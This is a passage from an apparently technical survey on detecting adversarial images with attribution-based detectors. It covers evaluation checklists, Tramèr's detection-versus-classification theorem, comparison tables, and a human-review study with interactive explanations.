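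Researchers have made images that result in both a wrong label and a misleading explanation. Such images are a particular concern for detectors based on attribution maps, which work only if the map looks unusual when the label is wrong.

The aware attack that lowered PASA's AUC from 0.98 to 0.69 took about 28 seconds per image, against 0.065 for ordinary PGD. An attacker who needs only one image can easily wait that long. Bhusal and colleagues also ran other detectors on the same images. The AUC of MagNet, which uses no explanations, fell from 0.91 to 0.51, and that of a detector based on the interquartile range of integrated gradients fell from 0.68 to 0.59. PASA still had the highest AUC, but the comparison does not show how the other detectors would do against attacks aimed at them.

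*Learning to Verify* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by attacking each detector on its own suspicion score. Its proposed detector had the highest AUC on all three image datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10). A version without the "signature" that gives the method its name had a higher AUC than the full detector against the aware attacks.

### What a convincing test includes

Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist for evaluating defences. For a detector, the main requirements are:

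- **A threat model.** The paper states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works.
- **Attacks on the whole system.** The attacker tries to get past the classifier and the detector together.
- **A variety of attacks.** At least one works without gradients, and some play no part in training the detector. BIM and PGD are so similar that testing both adds little, and FGSM should never be the only attack.
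- **Checks on the attacks themselves.** Attacks with many steps should beat those with one step, and a larger perturbation limit should make attacks more successful until nearly all succeed. If not, the attack is probably faulty.
- **Results on ordinary images.** These include the classifier's accuracy and a curve of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold.
- **Harmless changes.** The test includes random noise, rotations and common corruptions such as blur.
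- **Tests without each component.** For a detector that uses attribution maps, one version should leave the maps out.
- **Code and trained models.** Other researchers can then try to break the detector themselves.

Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could meet every requirement on the list, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet them all. The list is most helpful for finding reasons to doubt a result.

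PASA meets more of these requirements than most attribution-based detectors. Bhusal and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about the detector, reported true-positive rates at three false-positive rates, and measured the logits and the attribution map separately. They also increased PGD from 40 steps to 100 and found no significant performance loss. But their tests with these attackers used only one CIFAR-10 classifier, and a stronger attack could bring the AUC below 0.69.

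### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting adversarial images may be easier than classifying them correctly, but by less than it seems. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a robust detector for perturbations of size *e* can use it to build a robust classifier for perturbations of size *e*/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use.

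In the proof, the detector either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust on an ordinary image *x* at distance *e* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within *e* of *x*.

The classifier receives an image *z*, which an attacker may have moved up to *e*/2 away from *x*. It works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on *z*. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label.
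2. If the detector rejects *z*, the classifier searches all images within *e*/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and uses its label.

The search always succeeds, because *x* is within *e*/2 of *z* and the detector accepts *x*. The search may find a different image *w* first, but *w* is also within *e*/2 of *z*, so it is at most *e*/2 + *e*/2 = *e* from *x*. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of *w* is correct. The same argument applies if the detector accepts *z* immediately.

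Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier is slow because step 2 may require searching an enormous number of images, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a very robust detector would therefore be surprising, because the known obstacle to robust classification seems to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can make a network robust on every training image, but it is much less robust on new ones.

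### Using the theorem to check claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a claim about a detector with the best robust classifiers. Tramèr first estimates the share of images that the detector handles correctly under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + \text{classifier error}).$$

FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. For an L2 limit of 4, one CIFAR-10 detector had reported rates of at most 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks, with a classifier error of 5%. Its robust accuracy would therefore be at least 56%. The theorem would then imply that some classifier has at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at that limit.

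Tramèr did this calculation for 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the result implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table includes three methods that have been compared with attribution-based detectors and one, by Jha and colleagues, that uses attributions itself.

| Detector | Images and perturbation limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
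|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity of 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The implausible figures probably arose because most of these detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, while the theorem concerns the worst possible attack. Researchers later broke several of the detectors. The claim made for the attribution-based detector is modest enough to pass this check, but passing is not evidence that the claim is true.

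The same calculation gives reason to doubt Sim and Song's heatmap detector. It caught more than 93% of AutoAttack images with a limit of 0.3, its classifier mislabelled about 5% of ordinary images, and its highest implied false-positive rate was 10.6%. If that rate also applied to the AutoAttack test, these results would imply a classifier with at least 77% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.15, or about 38 of 255 grey levels. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of only 44% at 13 grey levels. The detector's result is believable for attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but not as a claim about all attacks.

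The theorem does not rule out a detector that catches careless attackers, because such a detector need not be robust to every perturbation of size *e*. Many published results cannot be checked with the theorem because they report only an AUC, which is not enough for the calculation. The proof does not cover adversarial patches, because their usual measure of size does not obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr shows only that nobody knew how to build a slow robust classifier with the implied accuracy, not that building one is hard. The comparison figures date from 2021 or earlier, so a new claim should be checked against newer classifiers.

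### Simpler detectors and robust training

Attribution-based detectors do not consistently beat simpler ones on the same images. In one test on traffic signs, the classifier's confidence was a much better detector of attacks than NoiseCAM. On photographs, PASA had a higher average AUC than simpler detectors, but its advantage was less consistent at a fixed false-positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught with its threshold set for 5% false positives. The attack limit was 8/255 for FGSM, PGD and BIM, and 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner.

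| Images and attack | PASA | Feature Squeezing | MagNet | Noise and softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet, FGSM | 15.1% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet, PGD | 99.1% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet, BIM | 16.3% | 12.9% | 0% | 58.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet, Carlini-Wagner | 87.3% | 13.5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, FGSM | 22.9% | 33.1% | 16.8% | 15.4% |
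| CIFAR-10 ResNet, PGD | 25.2% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, BIM | 10.9% | 3.2% | 16.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, Carlini-Wagner | 97.8% | 45.4% | 57.5% | 13.0% |

PASA did best in five of the eight rows, sometimes by a wide margin, and a detector that doesn't use explanations did best in the other three. On MNIST, PASA caught only 3.4% of Carlini-Wagner images, while MagNet caught 96.6%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

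Another alternative is robust training, which aims to label adversarial images correctly instead of flagging them. Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA only with other detectors, but Tramèr's theorems allow a rough comparison with robust classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 79% at a limit of 4/255. Tramèr proves the theorem in both directions, so this classifier could be made into a slow detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, even against attackers who know about the detector. At 8/255, PASA caught 10.9% of BIM images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

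The slow detector, however, would reject any ordinary image too close to one that the classifier labels differently, so it might reject or mislabel up to 21% of ordinary images. When attacks are rare, that could be worse than PASA's 5% false alarms. The choice between detection and robust training therefore depends on how common attacks are and how serious an error on an ordinary image is.

### People looking at explanations

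A system could also send flagged images to people and show them the explanations. In *i-Algebra*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021) tested whether interactive explanations help people recognise adversarial images. They altered 50 ImageNet photographs with an attack that misleads both a ResNet-50 classifier and its attribution map, and added 50 other, unaltered photographs. Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then tried to identify the adversarial images.

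In the baseline condition, the workers saw an ordinary attribution map. With i-Algebra, they could also select part of the image and see a new map for that part alone, or maps from earlier stages of the network. Overall accuracy rose by about 26%, while the average time per task rose from 60.45 to 303.54 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider the improvement worth the extra time. They show the accuracies only in a chart and do not say whether 26% means percentage points or a relative increase.

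The study is evidence that several views of a decision help more than one static map. It does not show that attribution maps help people more than the image and its predicted label alone, because no group worked without maps. Some of the improvement may come from spending five times as long on each task. Half of the images were adversarial, so the workers had much more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing alarms when only one in 557 is correct. The attack targeted a single map, and an attacker who knew about the additional views might try to mislead those too.

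In a related task, workers used i-Algebra to review an automated tool's decisions about which training images were poisoned. They judged 58.6% of the images correctly, so human review may not remove most of a detector's false alarms.

If each task in the adversarial-image study involved one image, checking the 50,085 alarms in the earlier example to find the 90 adversarial images would take about 840 hours with ordinary maps and 4,200 hours with i-Algebra.
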